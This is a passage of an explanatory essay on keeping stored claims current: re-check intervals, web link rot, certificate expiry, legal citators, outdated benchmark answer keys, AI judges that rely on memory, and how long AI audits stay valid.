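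Many conclusions also depend only partly on any one source. A truth maintenance system would treat a meta-analysis of 15 trials as needing all 15, so it would withdraw the result if a journal retracted one. But most of the meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues recalculated remained statistically significant without the retracted trials. The dependency record can identify which reviews to recalculate, though only recalculating them can show whether their conclusions still hold.

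Facts in a model's weights have no dependency record, so if the city withdraws its notice, nobody can trace which of the model's answers relied on it. A claim record can at least name the model and version that wrote a conclusion from memory, but if that model wrote 10,000 conclusions, someone must still re-check them all or guess which ones the notice affected. Searching for "Baker" would narrow the list but miss a conclusion about the contract that never mentions her. It is better for the model to find a source passage for each claim before storing it, and for a separate check to confirm that the passage supports the claim. People can then trace the stored claim to that passage, wherever the model first learned it.

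## How often should a checked claim be checked again?

A dependency record helps only after someone has learned that a source or a fact has changed. When a mayor resigns or a publisher rewrites a web page, usually nobody tells the people who stored related claims, so they have to check for themselves. Checking every claim every day would keep the store almost perfectly current, but each check takes computing time or a person's attention. The best interval depends on how fast the claim tends to change, how much work a check takes and how much harm a stale answer does.

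### A constant rate of change

In the simplest model, also used for the earlier estimates for football coaches and company owners, a claim changes at a constant rate of r per year. The chance that it still holds t years after a check is then e^(−rt). Some search systems express the same model as a half-life, which equals 0.69/r.

Suppose someone checks the claim every T years and corrects the record whenever it is wrong. The record is then stale for an average share of the time equal to

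1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT).

The fraction of time a claim is still true is the average of e^(−rt) between one check and the next, where r is the average number of changes per year and t is the number of years since the last check. With yearly checks, a claim that changes once every four years on average (r = 0.25) is stale about 12% of the time, and a claim that changes twice a year (r = 2) is stale about 57% of the time. Checking the second claim every six and a half weeks would bring it down to 12% too, because r multiplied by the time between checks would then be the same for both claims.

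When rT is small, the stale share is close to rT/2, because a change falls on average halfway between two checks. If each check costs c and a full year of staleness costs L, the yearly cost is about c/T + LrT/2. This is lowest at

T = √(2c/(rL)).

With c = 2, L = 100 and r = 0.25, the best interval is 0.4 years, or about five months. Checks and staleness then cost about 5 a year each. Yearly checks would raise the total from about 10 to 13.5, and monthly checks would raise it to 25. Because the interval depends on the square root of r, an estimate of r that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two and the total cost only about 25% too high.

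The shortcut becomes inaccurate for claims that change very fast. A check makes the record right until the next change, which is 1/r years away on average, so it prevents an average loss of at most L/r. If a check costs more than that, it is never worthwhile. With the costs above, this is true of any claim that changes more than 50 times a year. At 20 changes a year, checking is still worthwhile, but the shortcut gives an interval of 16 days instead of the exact 25.

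A claim can fail because the fact changes or because its source loses its standing, and the rate r should cover both. If the first happens 0.25 times a year and the second 0.05 times, r is 0.3. But the formula includes only harm done after the failure. When a journal retracts a paper, someone also has to review earlier uses of the claim, no matter how soon the next check comes.

### Estimating the rate

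A check shows whether a fact differs from the stored version but not how many times it has changed since the last look. Suppose someone checks a subscription price every month for a year and finds a new price 6 times out of 12. Six changes a year is too low an estimate, because the price may have changed twice in one month. If X of n checks find a change, a better estimate is

r ≈ −ln(1 − X/n) / T,

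which gives 8.3 changes a year here. The formula breaks down if every check finds a change, since the estimate is then infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to both the number of unchanged checks and the total, and for 12 changes in 12 monthly checks it gives about 39 a year.

Facts that rarely change provide little data for estimating how often they change. Five yearly checks that find no change are compatible with any rate from zero to about 0.6 changes a year at the usual 95% confidence level. Pooling similar facts, such as all the mayors in a country, is better than waiting decades for one office to produce enough changes. *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) presents two methods that update the estimate as a crawler, a program that collects web pages, keeps visiting a page. It proves that both eventually reach the true rate, but that guarantee helps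 little with a claim checked once a year.

Some evidence suggests that web pages follow the constant-rate model. For *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, Cho and Garcia-Molina had a crawler visit around 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. For pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the model's prediction. Daily visits could not distinguish one change in a day from several, and four months was too short to measure pages that rarely change. Cho and Garcia-Molina also note that pages updated on a regular schedule may not fit the model.

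The constant-rate model can fail badly for scheduled changes such as elections. Suppose a city chooses a new mayor every four years. The average rate is 0.25 changes a year, so the formula recommends a check every 0.4 years, or ten in each term. Nine of the ten would find no change, and the record could still be wrong for almost five months after the handover. A single check on the day the new mayor takes office would do better. Resignations and deaths fit a constant rate more closely. If 3% of mayors leave office this way each year, the formula, with its other inputs unchanged, recommends an additional check about every 14 months.

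### Dividing a fixed number of checks

Search engines can visit only a limited number of pages a day, so they have to choose which ones to visit. Cho and Garcia-Molina showed that checking fast-changing pages more often is a mistake if every page counts equally and the aim is to keep as many copies correct as possible.

Their simplest example has two items and only one check a day. The slow item changes once a day, at an unknown time. A check at noon has a 1/2 chance of finding that it has already changed, and the corrected copy then stays right for the remaining half day, so the expected gain is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 of a day. The fast item changes nine times a day, once in each ninth of the day. A check in the middle of one of these periods also has a 1/2 chance of finding a change, but the corrected copy stays right for only another 1/18 of a day, so the expected gain is 1/2 × 1/18 = 1/36 of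 a day. The slow item should therefore get the check. The constant-rate model leads to the same choice, because a daily check keeps the slow item right 63% of the time and the fast one only 11%.

With more checks to spend, the best plan still neglects the fastest items. Cho and Garcia-Molina calculated it for five items and a total of five checks a day:

| Changes per day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
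| Checks per day, to keep the most copies correct | 1.15 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Checks per day, to keep outdated copies from getting old | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.07 | 1.09 |

The policy in the bottom row instead minimises the average time since an outdated copy stopped being correct, so it never stops rechecking any item. It suits an operator who can tolerate a price from this morning but not one from last year.

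Cho and Garcia-Molina used change rates from their 1999 data to estimate how many copies of 100 million pages would stay current with an average of one visit per page per month. Visiting pages in proportion to how often they change would keep 12% of the copies current, visiting all pages equally often would keep 57% current, and the best schedule would keep 62% current. Most of the benefit therefore comes from not visiting the fastest-changing pages more often than the rest, and a system without change rates for individual pages loses little by visiting them all equally often.

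Importance can reverse the result. Suppose a stale copy of the fast item does w times as much harm as a stale copy of the slow one. Under the constant-rate model, if every daily check must go to the same item, the fast item should get them when w is above 5.7. If the operator can split the checks, the fast item should get some when w is above 2.4. *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) likewise reports that weighting pages by importance substantially changes the best plan.

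A system should not give people an old copy of a fact just because re-checking it is a low priority. If a share price changes every few seconds, the system should fetch it when someone asks, and store only dated statements such as the closing price on 4 December.

### How quickly systematic reviews age

Medical researchers have measured how long one kind of checked conclusion lasts. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005, looking for signals that a review needed updating. A signal could be new evidence that changed a main result's statistical significance or altered the size of the effect by at least half, or a qualitative change that would matter to doctors, such as news of a serious harm.

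Such a signal appeared for 57 of the reviews, and the median time without one was 5.5 years. But 23% had a signal within two years of publication, 15% had one within a year, and 7% already had one when published. Signals appeared sooner for reviews of heart and circulatory medicine and for reviews whose trials had conflicting results. The researchers judged the signals without consulting specialists in each subject, who might have dismissed some and noticed others.

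A median of 5.5 years corresponds to r = 0.13. The constant-rate model then predicts signals for 12% of reviews within one year and 22% within two, close to the observed 15% and 23%. It doesn't account for the 7% that were already out of date at publication, because it counts from publication and reviewers stop searching for trials well before then. Measured from the end of the search, only 4% of reviews had a signal within a year. A claim's expiry date should therefore be counted from the last search, since a review published today may rest on a search from 2025.

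The rate also varies with the field. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate of just under three years for the median life of a review in fields where researchers publish a lot. Checking also takes the most work in these fields. Researchers updating a review on nerve pain in animals only three years after the original found 11,000 new publications to screen.

Many updates change nothing important. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 medical reviews that the Cochrane network published in 2010. By June 2017, their authors had updated 293 of them. Of the 204 updates that included a meta-analysis of the main outcome, eight changed the conclusion. This is far below the 57% of reviews in which Shojania and colleagues found a signal for updating, but such a signal is a looser standard than a changed conclusion,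 and 111 of the 204 updates added no new trials to the main meta-analysis. It would have taken less work to search for new trials first and redo the analysis only when the search found some.

### Dead links and changed pages

Web sources can fail in ways that journals mostly avoid. A link may stop leading to a page (link rot), or it may still work but lead to different content (content drift). A 2014 study described in the Columbia Journalism Review found that nearly half the links in US Supreme Court opinions led to content that had changed or disappeared.

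The Pew Research Center sampled web pages from 2013 to 2023 and tried to open them in October 2023. *Pew Research on Link Rot* (DSHR's Blog, 2024) reports that 25% no longer worked. For 16%, the page was gone but its site still existed, and for 9% the whole site was gone. Of the pages from 2013, 38% no longer worked, a loss of about 5% a year if the rate was constant.

Links probably don't die at a constant rate. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) describes a study of 27.3 million web addresses from the Archive's own collection, dating from 1996 to 2021. About 65% were dead in 2023, and most of those had died within a few years of appearing, though some of the oldest sites were still running. It therefore makes sense to check new links early and to wait longer before rechecking a link that has worked for ten years.

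*Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) traced scholarly works that cite material in European research archives that have since shut down. In almost 37% of these works, the cited material had disappeared before the work was published, in some cases more than ten years before. Checking every link just before publication would have caught these dead links.

All these figures depend on software to detect whether a page still works, which is difficult because the status code a web server sends with every response can be misleading. Code 404 means that the server can't find the page, and code 200 means success, but a server may also send 200 with an error message, a test for robots or an empty page. To measure how much this matters, Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, used a simple program in October 2026 to try to open 4,795 addresses from ExpertQA,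 a set of answers from 2023 whose claims and sources experts had checked.

Status codes and missing domains identified 11.8% of the addresses as dead. The share that no longer showed the cited content was 16.0% after adding addresses that returned an error message or substitute page with code 200. These misleading responses had a much larger effect on the estimate of content drift. Among claims that the source had supported in 2023 and whose page returned code 200, 21.9% seemed to have lost their support, but the figure fell to 5.8% once Zhang excluded responses that did not contain the real page. Of the 274 apparent losses, 217 were failed downloads.

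The 5.8% is uncertain. A language model sorted the responses, and a review of a sample showed that it had rejected some usable pages, so it may have discarded a few real losses too. The calculation also excludes the 26% of addresses that blocked the program. Still, over three years, a checker that relied on status codes would have raised almost four false alarms for every real loss of support.

Simple tests remove most of these errors. Zhang's best combination rejected a response if the site had redirected a specific address to its homepage, if the text was shorter than 930 characters, or if it closely resembled the site's response to a made-up address. This caught 86% of the unusable responses in the reviewed sample and wrongly rejected about 6% of the good ones.

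### Detecting a changed source

Once a program has the real page, it can compare that page with what the original checker saw. The method that takes the least computing is to compare hashes, which are short strings calculated from a text. With SHA-256, a widely used method, changing one comma produces a completely different string, so if two hashes match, the texts are in practice identical. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) uses SHA-256 to compare the readable text of web pages from day to day, and treats a new hash only as a sign of a possible update.

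That caution makes sense because a hash can't show what changed. Today's date in the page header is enough to alter it. A stored snapshot takes more space but allows a program to compare the two texts and find the edited sentence. Some sites, including Wikipedia, number their versions, so a claim record can store the version number and ask the site for the differences. A system that combines these methods could work as follows:

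1. Fetch the page and confirm that the response contains its main content. If it doesn't, record "could not check" and try again later.
2. Compare hashes. If they match, the source is unchanged.
3. If they differ, search the new page for the exact passage that supported the claim. If it is still there, check that no correction or new date nearby alters its meaning.
4. If the passage has gone or has changed, have a person or a model compare the claim with the new text and give a new verdict.

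A page often changes while the fact it supports stays the same. The city may redesign its website, fix a spelling mistake or move Baker's biography to another address. Missing a change in the fact because the page stayed the same is more dangerous. An unmaintained page naming Adams as mayor can keep the same hash for years after Baker takes office, because a hash only shows whether the page's contents have changed. A retraction can also appear only in a separate notice, leaving the paper's text as it was. For facts that can change, a system has to search for newer sources as well as reopen the old one.

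Snapshots are also useful when the source disappears. Of Pew's 5.4 million addresses, 26% were dead. The Internet Archive found stored copies for 16% of the total, leaving one in ten with neither a live page nor a copy. Without a snapshot, it can be impossible to tell why a claim and its source disagree. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) compared 98,020 claims in Google's AI summaries with the cited pages. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims, and for another 7.0% the text the program retrieved did not address the claim. Some of those claims may never have had support, while others may have lost it through an edit or a failed download. Telling these cases apart would require a copy of the page as Google read it.

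### Expiry dates for web security certificates

So far, only the checker has looked for changes. The alternatives are to give each record an expiry date, to have someone send a notice when a record fails, or to ask for a record's current status when it is used. Web security engineers have tried all three on a very large scale.

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file in which a company called a certification authority confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to that web address. Like a claim record, the certificate has a checker, an issue date and an expiry date. It can become unreliable before it expires if someone steals the key or the address changes hands. The authority then revokes it, in some circumstances within 24 hours. Browsers can learn of this from a revocation list, which is a form of notification, or by asking a status service during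 the connection, which is a check at the moment of use.

*Ballot SC081v3* (2025) says that neither revoking bad certificates nor checking their status online works well enough. It comes from the CA/Browser Forum, where certification authorities and browser makers agree on rules. The ballot points out that several parties have to act before a revocation protects anyone, and that authorities don't revoke every bad certificate, or don't do it in time. Status checks raise privacy concerns and slow down web pages, since one page may load content from dozens of addresses. They also time out, and the browser may then give up on getting an answer. A browser can check an expiry date against its own clock, without a message from anyone.

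The Forum therefore voted to shorten certificates' lives. Twenty-five authorities and four browser makers (Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla) voted in favour, five authorities abstained and nobody voted against. According to PostQuantum's *SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025), the maximum lifetime falls from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Hicks's *47-Day TLS Certificates* confirms that the first step took effect on time.

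The ballot's second limit, on reusing old checks, matters as much for claim records. An authority may reuse an earlier check that the applicant controls the web address, but the ballot cuts the maximum age of that check from 398 days to 10. Under the old rules, an authority could issue a 398-day certificate using a 398-day-old check, so a browser might rely on evidence almost 800 days old. By 2029, that evidence will be at most 57 days old. A claim store that renews expiry dates without repeating the checks would also end up relying on old evidence.

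The ballot's case for shorter certificate lifetimes rests on known weaknesses, without a measurement of how much harm the change will prevent. Short lifetimes suit certificates unusually well because software can renew them automatically with little effort. By the square-root formula, a check that takes a hundredth of the effort justifies an interval a tenth as long. A claim that a doctor has to review by hand can't follow the same schedule. Expiry also blocks records that are still correct, which is a nuisance for a website and would be pointless for the result of a 1990 election.

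### How well do legal citators flag overruled cases?

Lawyers rely mainly on notices and on checks made when they use a case. A court decision can lose its authority when a later court overrules it, sometimes decades afterwards, so an expiry date would make little sense. Before citing a case, a lawyer looks it up in a citator, a database that records how later decisions have treated it and displays a warning if the treatment was negative. This check is only as reliable as the database, which depends on someone reading each new decision and labelling its effect on older ones.

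In 2018, the law librarian Paul Hellyer tested the three main American citators on 357 pairs of cases where at least one of them had labelled the later case's treatment of the earlier one as negative. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine takes on Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) puts the failure rates, counting both missed and wrongly described treatments, at 33% for Shepard's, 38% for KeyCite and 72% for BCite. All three found negative treatment in only 53 of the pairs.

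Hellyer's sample left out any negative treatment that all three citators had missed, so the true rates may be higher. He accepted any label that a reasonable expert might choose, so for some pairs both "criticised" and "questioned" counted as correct. Some of the errors were serious. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, the US Supreme Court had overruled four of the cases in the sample. Each citator had mislabelled at least one of them, and one had mislabelled three. Hellyer also found that a wrong label on one case could lead to wrong labels on others.

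Language models might take over some of the labelling. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested several models from 2025 on 239 of Hellyer's pairs. The best one chose the right label out of five broad groups for 79.1% of the pairs, though always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%. With the 16 detailed labels, the best score was 67.7%. The best model also missed 30% of the cases that a court had overruled or otherwise invalidated, even though the researchers had picked out the relevant paragraphs for it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better in earlier tests by the Free Law Project (2025), a non-profit that publishes court records, with over 90% recall. Current models are much stronger and may well do better still.

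In 2026, the legal software company Filevine released a citator that checks and flags single passages instead of whole decisions, much as a claim record covers one statement instead of its entire source. It searches for later decisions with similar reasoning as well as those that cite the case, so it can find contradictory rulings that don't mention each other. But a lawyer who checks one passage may not learn that a court reversed the decision on another point. Filevine's evaluation covers its tool for finding invented citations, not the citator, so it is unclear whether this design makes fewer errors than older ones.

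An unreliable notice is still worth having, because it reduces the number of changes that routine checks have to find. If notices catch a share p of all changes promptly, the changes that remain arrive at a rate of (1 − p)r, and the best interval between routine checks becomes

T = √(2c/((1 − p)rL)).

A service that catches two-thirds of changes, roughly Shepard's success rate in Hellyer's sample, would lengthen the interval between checks in the earlier example from 0.4 years to 0.7. False alarms reduce the saving because each one prompts an unnecessary check. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) addresses the same problem for search engines, which have to schedule visits using imperfect signs that a page has changed. For the mayor's record, an operator could set the expiry date to the end of the term, subscribe to the city's announcements, and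 still look up the name before sending a contract for signature.

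## What happens when answer keys and AI judges are out of date?

On SelfAware, a set of test questions released in 2023, a model gets credit for naming China as the world's most populous country and no credit for the correct answer, India. The United Nations estimated that India overtook China in April 2023, so the stored answer was probably out of date before anyone used it.

Researchers use answer keys, which are lists of answers stored as correct, to score models on benchmarks, and developers use them to reward models during training. In one common method, a model answers each question several times, and the training program compares each answer's reward with the average. Suppose an outdated key lists "China", and a model answers "India" nine times and "China" once. "China" earns a reward of 1 and each "India" earns 0, so the average is 0.1. "China" is 0.9 above the average and each "India"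 is 0.1 below it, so the program adjusts the weights to make "China" more likely. Someone can correct the key after a test and rescore the saved answers, but correcting it after training doesn't change the weights back.

### How many stored answers are outdated?

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined the keys of five popular benchmarks:

1. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, meaning those with a factual answer that can change. In a sample of 150 questions it found all of them, but its scores imply that about one in six of those it picked were not time-sensitive.
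2. On 18 and 19 July 2025, a program looked up the current answers. It tried Wikipedia first, which supplied only 22% of them, then broke the question into parts and ran up to 15 Google searches. People who reviewed 105 results judged 89.5% accurate.
3. Eight models answered the questions, and a language model judged whether two answers stated the same fact. It agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

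For each question, let k be the answer in the key, s the answer from the search and m the model's answer. The three measures are:

- dataset drift score = share of questions with k ≠ s
- evaluation misleading rate = share with m = s and m ≠ k
- temporal alignment gap = (share with m = s) − (share with m = k)

Here is how they work on five questions:

| Question | Key (k) | Search (s) | Model (m) |
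|---|---|---|---|
| Most populous country? | China | India | India |
| Who is the mayor? | Adams | Baker | Adams |
| How many provinces does Vietnam have? | 63 | 34 | 58 |
| Japan's currency? | Yen | Yen | Yen |
| World's tallest building? | Burj Khalifa | Burj Khalifa | Shanghai Tower |

Three of the five stored answers are outdated, so the drift score is 60%. The key marks a current answer wrong only on the population question, so the misleading rate is 20%. The model matches two search answers and two stored ones, so it scores 40% with either set and the alignment gap is zero. That gap doesn't show that the key marked one current answer wrong and one outdated answer right.

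The table below gives the published results. The last two columns are percentages of the time-sensitive questions only.

| Benchmark | Released | Time-sensitive questions (% of all) | Drift score | Highest misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2 | 37.1 | 19.9 |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8 | 63.8 | 17.1 |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
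| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2 | 28.3 | 22.5 |

The misleading rate was above 10% in 32 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The effect on whole-benchmark scores was much smaller. On TruthfulQA, outdated answers in the key lowered GPT-4o mini's score by about 4.5 percentage points, but the model also got credit for some outdated answers of its own, so the net loss was about 3 points. On TriviaQA, the loss was less than half a point before counting any such credit.

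Even so, an outdated answer key can put the wrong model ahead. On BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, Llama 3.1 8B beat Ministral 8B by 70% to 55% when scored against the key. When scored against the search answers, Ministral led by 60% to 58%.

### Why the 64% figure is probably wrong

BoolQ's answers are all yes or no, so a drift score of 64% would mean that the key disagreed with the current answers more often than coin flips would. Other figures from Jiang and colleagues show that the score can be at most 39.3%. GPT-4o mini matched the search answer on 77.8% of these questions, including 17.1% on which it contradicted the key. On the other 60.7% it matched both, so the key and the search agreed on at least that share of the questions.

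The yes-or-no format allows a closer estimate. If the key and the search disagree, a model that answers yes or no must match exactly one of them. The share of questions on which it does so is

2 × misleading rate − alignment gap,

which for GPT-4o mini is 2 × 17.1 − 4.4 = 29.8%. The other seven models give 26 to 28%, so the true figure is probably about 30%.

The published 63.78% equals the share of BoolQ questions on which another model, Qwen2.5 14B, matched the search answer. The 24.19% for Natural Questions also equals that model's result on the same benchmark, so both look like copying errors. For Natural Questions, the formula gives a drift score of at least 35%. The corrected scores for the five benchmarks then run from about 28% to 37%, or somewhat higher if Natural Questions is well above its minimum, so BoolQ no longer stands out.

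Some of this apparent drift is still not real change. About one search result in ten was wrong, and a wrong result usually counts as drift. Answers in the key may also have been wrong from the start. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites a clinical benchmark in which at least 27% of the stored answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

The eight models date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest with a published size has 14 billion weights. Newer models probably lose more points to the same outdated answer keys, because a model that knew every current answer would lose credit on every outdated entry, about 7% of all questions on TruthfulQA. This matters most when comparing the best models, whose scores differ by only a few points.

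### Judges that rely on what they remember

Models often answer in whole sentences, which simple text matching can't score reliably. Researchers therefore give the question, the stored answer and the model's answer to a second model, called a judge, and ask it whether the two answers agree. Updating an outdated entry in the answer key corrects the scoring only if the judge follows the key.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing stored answers with false ones and asking 13 judges to score answers against the replacements. With random replacements of the same type, such as one person's name for another's, GPT-4o's accuracy on questions from FreshQA fell from 97% to 64%. It often rejected answers that matched the new key. With plausible replacements, which are closer to a real update of the key, its accuracy fell only from 98% to 90%. GPT-5's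 accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with random replacements and 0.3 with plausible ones.

The judges' own knowledge seems to be the cause. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge had given. It was also smaller for fast-changing facts, perhaps because the judges' beliefs about them were weaker. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step cut its loss on plausible replacements from 8.4 points to 2.1. Judges' failure to follow an updated key therefore looks like a modest problem for current facts, at least with models as strong as GPT-5.

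The problem is much larger when an AI judge has no answer key and must rely on what it learned in training. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested models on checking reference lists for invented papers. Without any lookup, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers in a set published mostly between 2021 and 2023, and 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. Eight of the 12 models, including GPT-5.1, wrongly flagged 60 to 89% of the newer papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the latest training cutoffs, wrongly flagged only 12% and 7%, about the same as for the older papers.

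These two models may judge unfamiliar papers more carefully, or they may have seen the newer papers in training, in which case a later cutoff only postpones the problem. Kim and colleagues found some evidence of better judgement in Opus but could not settle the question.

The errors can have serious consequences. In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICLR used an automated reference checker and rejected papers with references confirmed to be invented. If a conference checked 1,000 recent references, 20 of them invented, a checker with GPT-5.1's false-positive rate would flag 744 of the 980 real ones.

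The pattern is similar for news. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) reports that models asked whether news passages were fabricated said yes for nearly half of the genuine ones. The passages came from 2026, and when asked about 20 events from that year, every model answered "unknown" for all of them. The study did not test older news for comparison, so the models may also be too suspicious of news in general.

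None of these experiments covers reward models, which score answers during training and often work without a key. A reward model whose training data doesn't mention Baker could score the correct answer lower and so train the new model to prefer "Adams". The mechanism is the same as for other judges, but no one appears to have measured the size of the effect.

### Can a record of replacements help a judge?

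One seemingly obvious remedy is to give the judge a list of outdated items and their replacements. Shah and colleagues tested this on internet standards, which the standards body sometimes replaces with new documents. They took 48 replacements and asked questions of the form "As of date D, which document specifies T?" Four judges checked answers that cited either the right document or a replaced one. Each judge received the title, date and summary of both documents, with any statement that one had replaced the other removed.

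When the judges had a correct record of which documents had been replaced, they caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup without a language model would too. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
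|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Giving the judges an incomplete record was worse than giving them none. Changing its wording from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Warning that the record might be incomplete, or calling it an unverified note, restored most of the catches for every judge but Gemma, but also brought back false alarms about older documents that later ones had amended but not replaced. A better design would use ordinary software to look up recorded replacements and ask the judge about documents with no recorded replacement, without showing it the record.

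However, the judges nearly always accepted the older document when a question gave a date before it was replaced. A judge given dated evidence can therefore score an answer for the date in the question.

### Scores that change with the date in the prompt

An automatically inserted date in the system prompt can change a model's scores even on questions whose answers never change. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with dates throughout 2024 and kept everything else fixed. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the gap between a model's scores on its best and worst dates averaged 7.8 percentage points and reached 14.4. On multiple-choice tests, the gap averaged 2.5 points and reached 6.1.

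These gaps are between the best and worst of about 365 runs, so they are much larger than the typical difference between two days. The maths test also seems to have had only about 132 questions, because eight of the nine models' gaps are whole multiples of 1/132. A gap of 14 points would then be only 19 answers. No date was consistently better. Two models' scores moved in the same direction on 51% of dates, about what chance would produce.

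*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) gives a better idea of the usual effect. It compares randomly chosen dates between 2024 and 2026 on six models and four benchmarks. In the median case, scores differed by 2.3 points between two dates, but 6.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Changing the date by one day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processed at once.

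This noise makes it harder to measure the effect of renewing an answer key. If researchers rerun a model after renewing the key, some answers will change because the date has changed. Fixing the date prevents this. When Zahran and colleagues fixed both the date and the rest of the setup, they got identical text on every rerun. But none of the 11 widely used testing programs they examined fixes the date by default.

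Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing the date from the prompt, or keeping it fixed and reporting it. Removing it makes sense for maths, but the model needs a date to answer questions about current facts. The Vietnamese results suggest putting that date in the question.

### Dated keys and their costs

A dated key stores each answer with its valid time, the period when the answer is true. For the most populous country, it would list China until April 2023 and India from then on. Each question includes a date, such as "As of January 2020", and an answer is correct if its valid time covers that date. If the answer matches a different entry, the scoring program can mark it as right for another period instead of wrong. The key also needs record time, the date each entry was recorded, because demographers may revise their estimate of when India overtook China.

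The same method works in training if the prompt gives the date. *TruthRL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for truthful answers, includes a prompt that states when the user asked the question. A developer can then keep an older question and reward the answer that was correct on that date.

Finding the dates takes the most work. Phan and Nguyen had an official table for Vietnam's reform and compared it with an independent source. The table and the source agreed on 10,564 of 10,565 pairs of old and new wards, but the researchers still had to correct three codes and add a missing pair. Few subjects have records this good. Phan and Nguyen also compared ten earlier test sets, and only three of them clearly score outdated answers separately.

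Updating an answer key by automatic search is less work than updating it by hand, but it adds errors. Suppose 30 of 100 time-sensitive answers are outdated and the search is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the answer has changed. Replacing every answer with the search result would fix 27 of the 30 outdated answers but introduce errors in about seven of the 70 correct ones. It would be better to have a person check only the answers where the key and the search disagree, which would be at most 37 here.

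Judges that search have similar problems. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to databases of papers, it caught more invented references, but its false alarm rate on mostly older papers rose from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a paper as soon as one database had no match, although each database is incomplete and new papers take time to appear. Flagging a paper only when no database has it would avoid many of these errors. Reminding the models of their training cutoff reduced false alarms on recent papers, mostly because the models then declined to decide.

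Updating an answer key also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly in 2025. The benchmark's maintainers then change 50 stored answers, and a new model scores 750 in 2026. If the older model's saved answers score 720 with the new key, 20 of the 50 extra correct answers come from the key. But rescoring is unfair to the 2025 model, which could not have known about changes in 2026. Comparing the two models on the 950 questions whose stored answers stayed the same avoids both problems, if the maintainers kept the old key and someone saved the older model's answers.

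## How long do AI audits, evaluations and safety cases stay valid?

A benchmark score applies only to the system that was tested, even if the answer key is perfect. Audits, safety evaluations and developers' arguments for releasing a model have the same limit, because they rest on claims of the form "this model, with these instructions, tools and filters, behaved in this way on this date". If the testers made no mistakes, such a claim stays true. But it may stop being a good reason to rely on the system if the provider changes the system or people start using it for something riskier.

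Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, express this in terms of a decision D and the evidence E behind it. The decision is justified if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D),

where Conf is the confidence that the evidence is good enough for that decision, and τ is a threshold that rises with the stakes. They leave open how to calculate the confidence, so this is a definition more than a tool. But it explains why a record has no single lifespan. A year-old bias test might still be good enough for a model that sorts newsletters, and no longer good enough for one that rejects job applicants.

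### A repeated audit

Auditors rarely repeat an audit, so it is hard to know how quickly such records go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit three times in 13 months. Language models read a pitch from an invented start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The founders differed only in their universities and their names, which signalled gender and origin. Each run tested 216 combinations 25 times per pitch, and the whole study took 248,400 model calls. The main comparison was between founders from Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua and founders from less famous universities in the same countries. Facchini argues that the preference for famous universities is large enough to track, but does not argue that it is unfair.

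The September 2025 audit covered four models. A year later, Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the platform that hosted DeepSeek-V3.1 had withdrawn it from the service used in the audit. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still answered under the same name. It still gave more to founders from elite universities, but the difference had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Its preference for French names over white American ones, 0.30 standard deviations in 2025, had disappeared.

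This is fairly good evidence that something behind the name had changed, since the prompts were byte-for-byte identical. Taken together, the audit's nine effects differed between the two years by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). But no single effect differed by more than chance would explain under the stricter test, which treats the 36 founder names as the sample instead of the thousands of calls.

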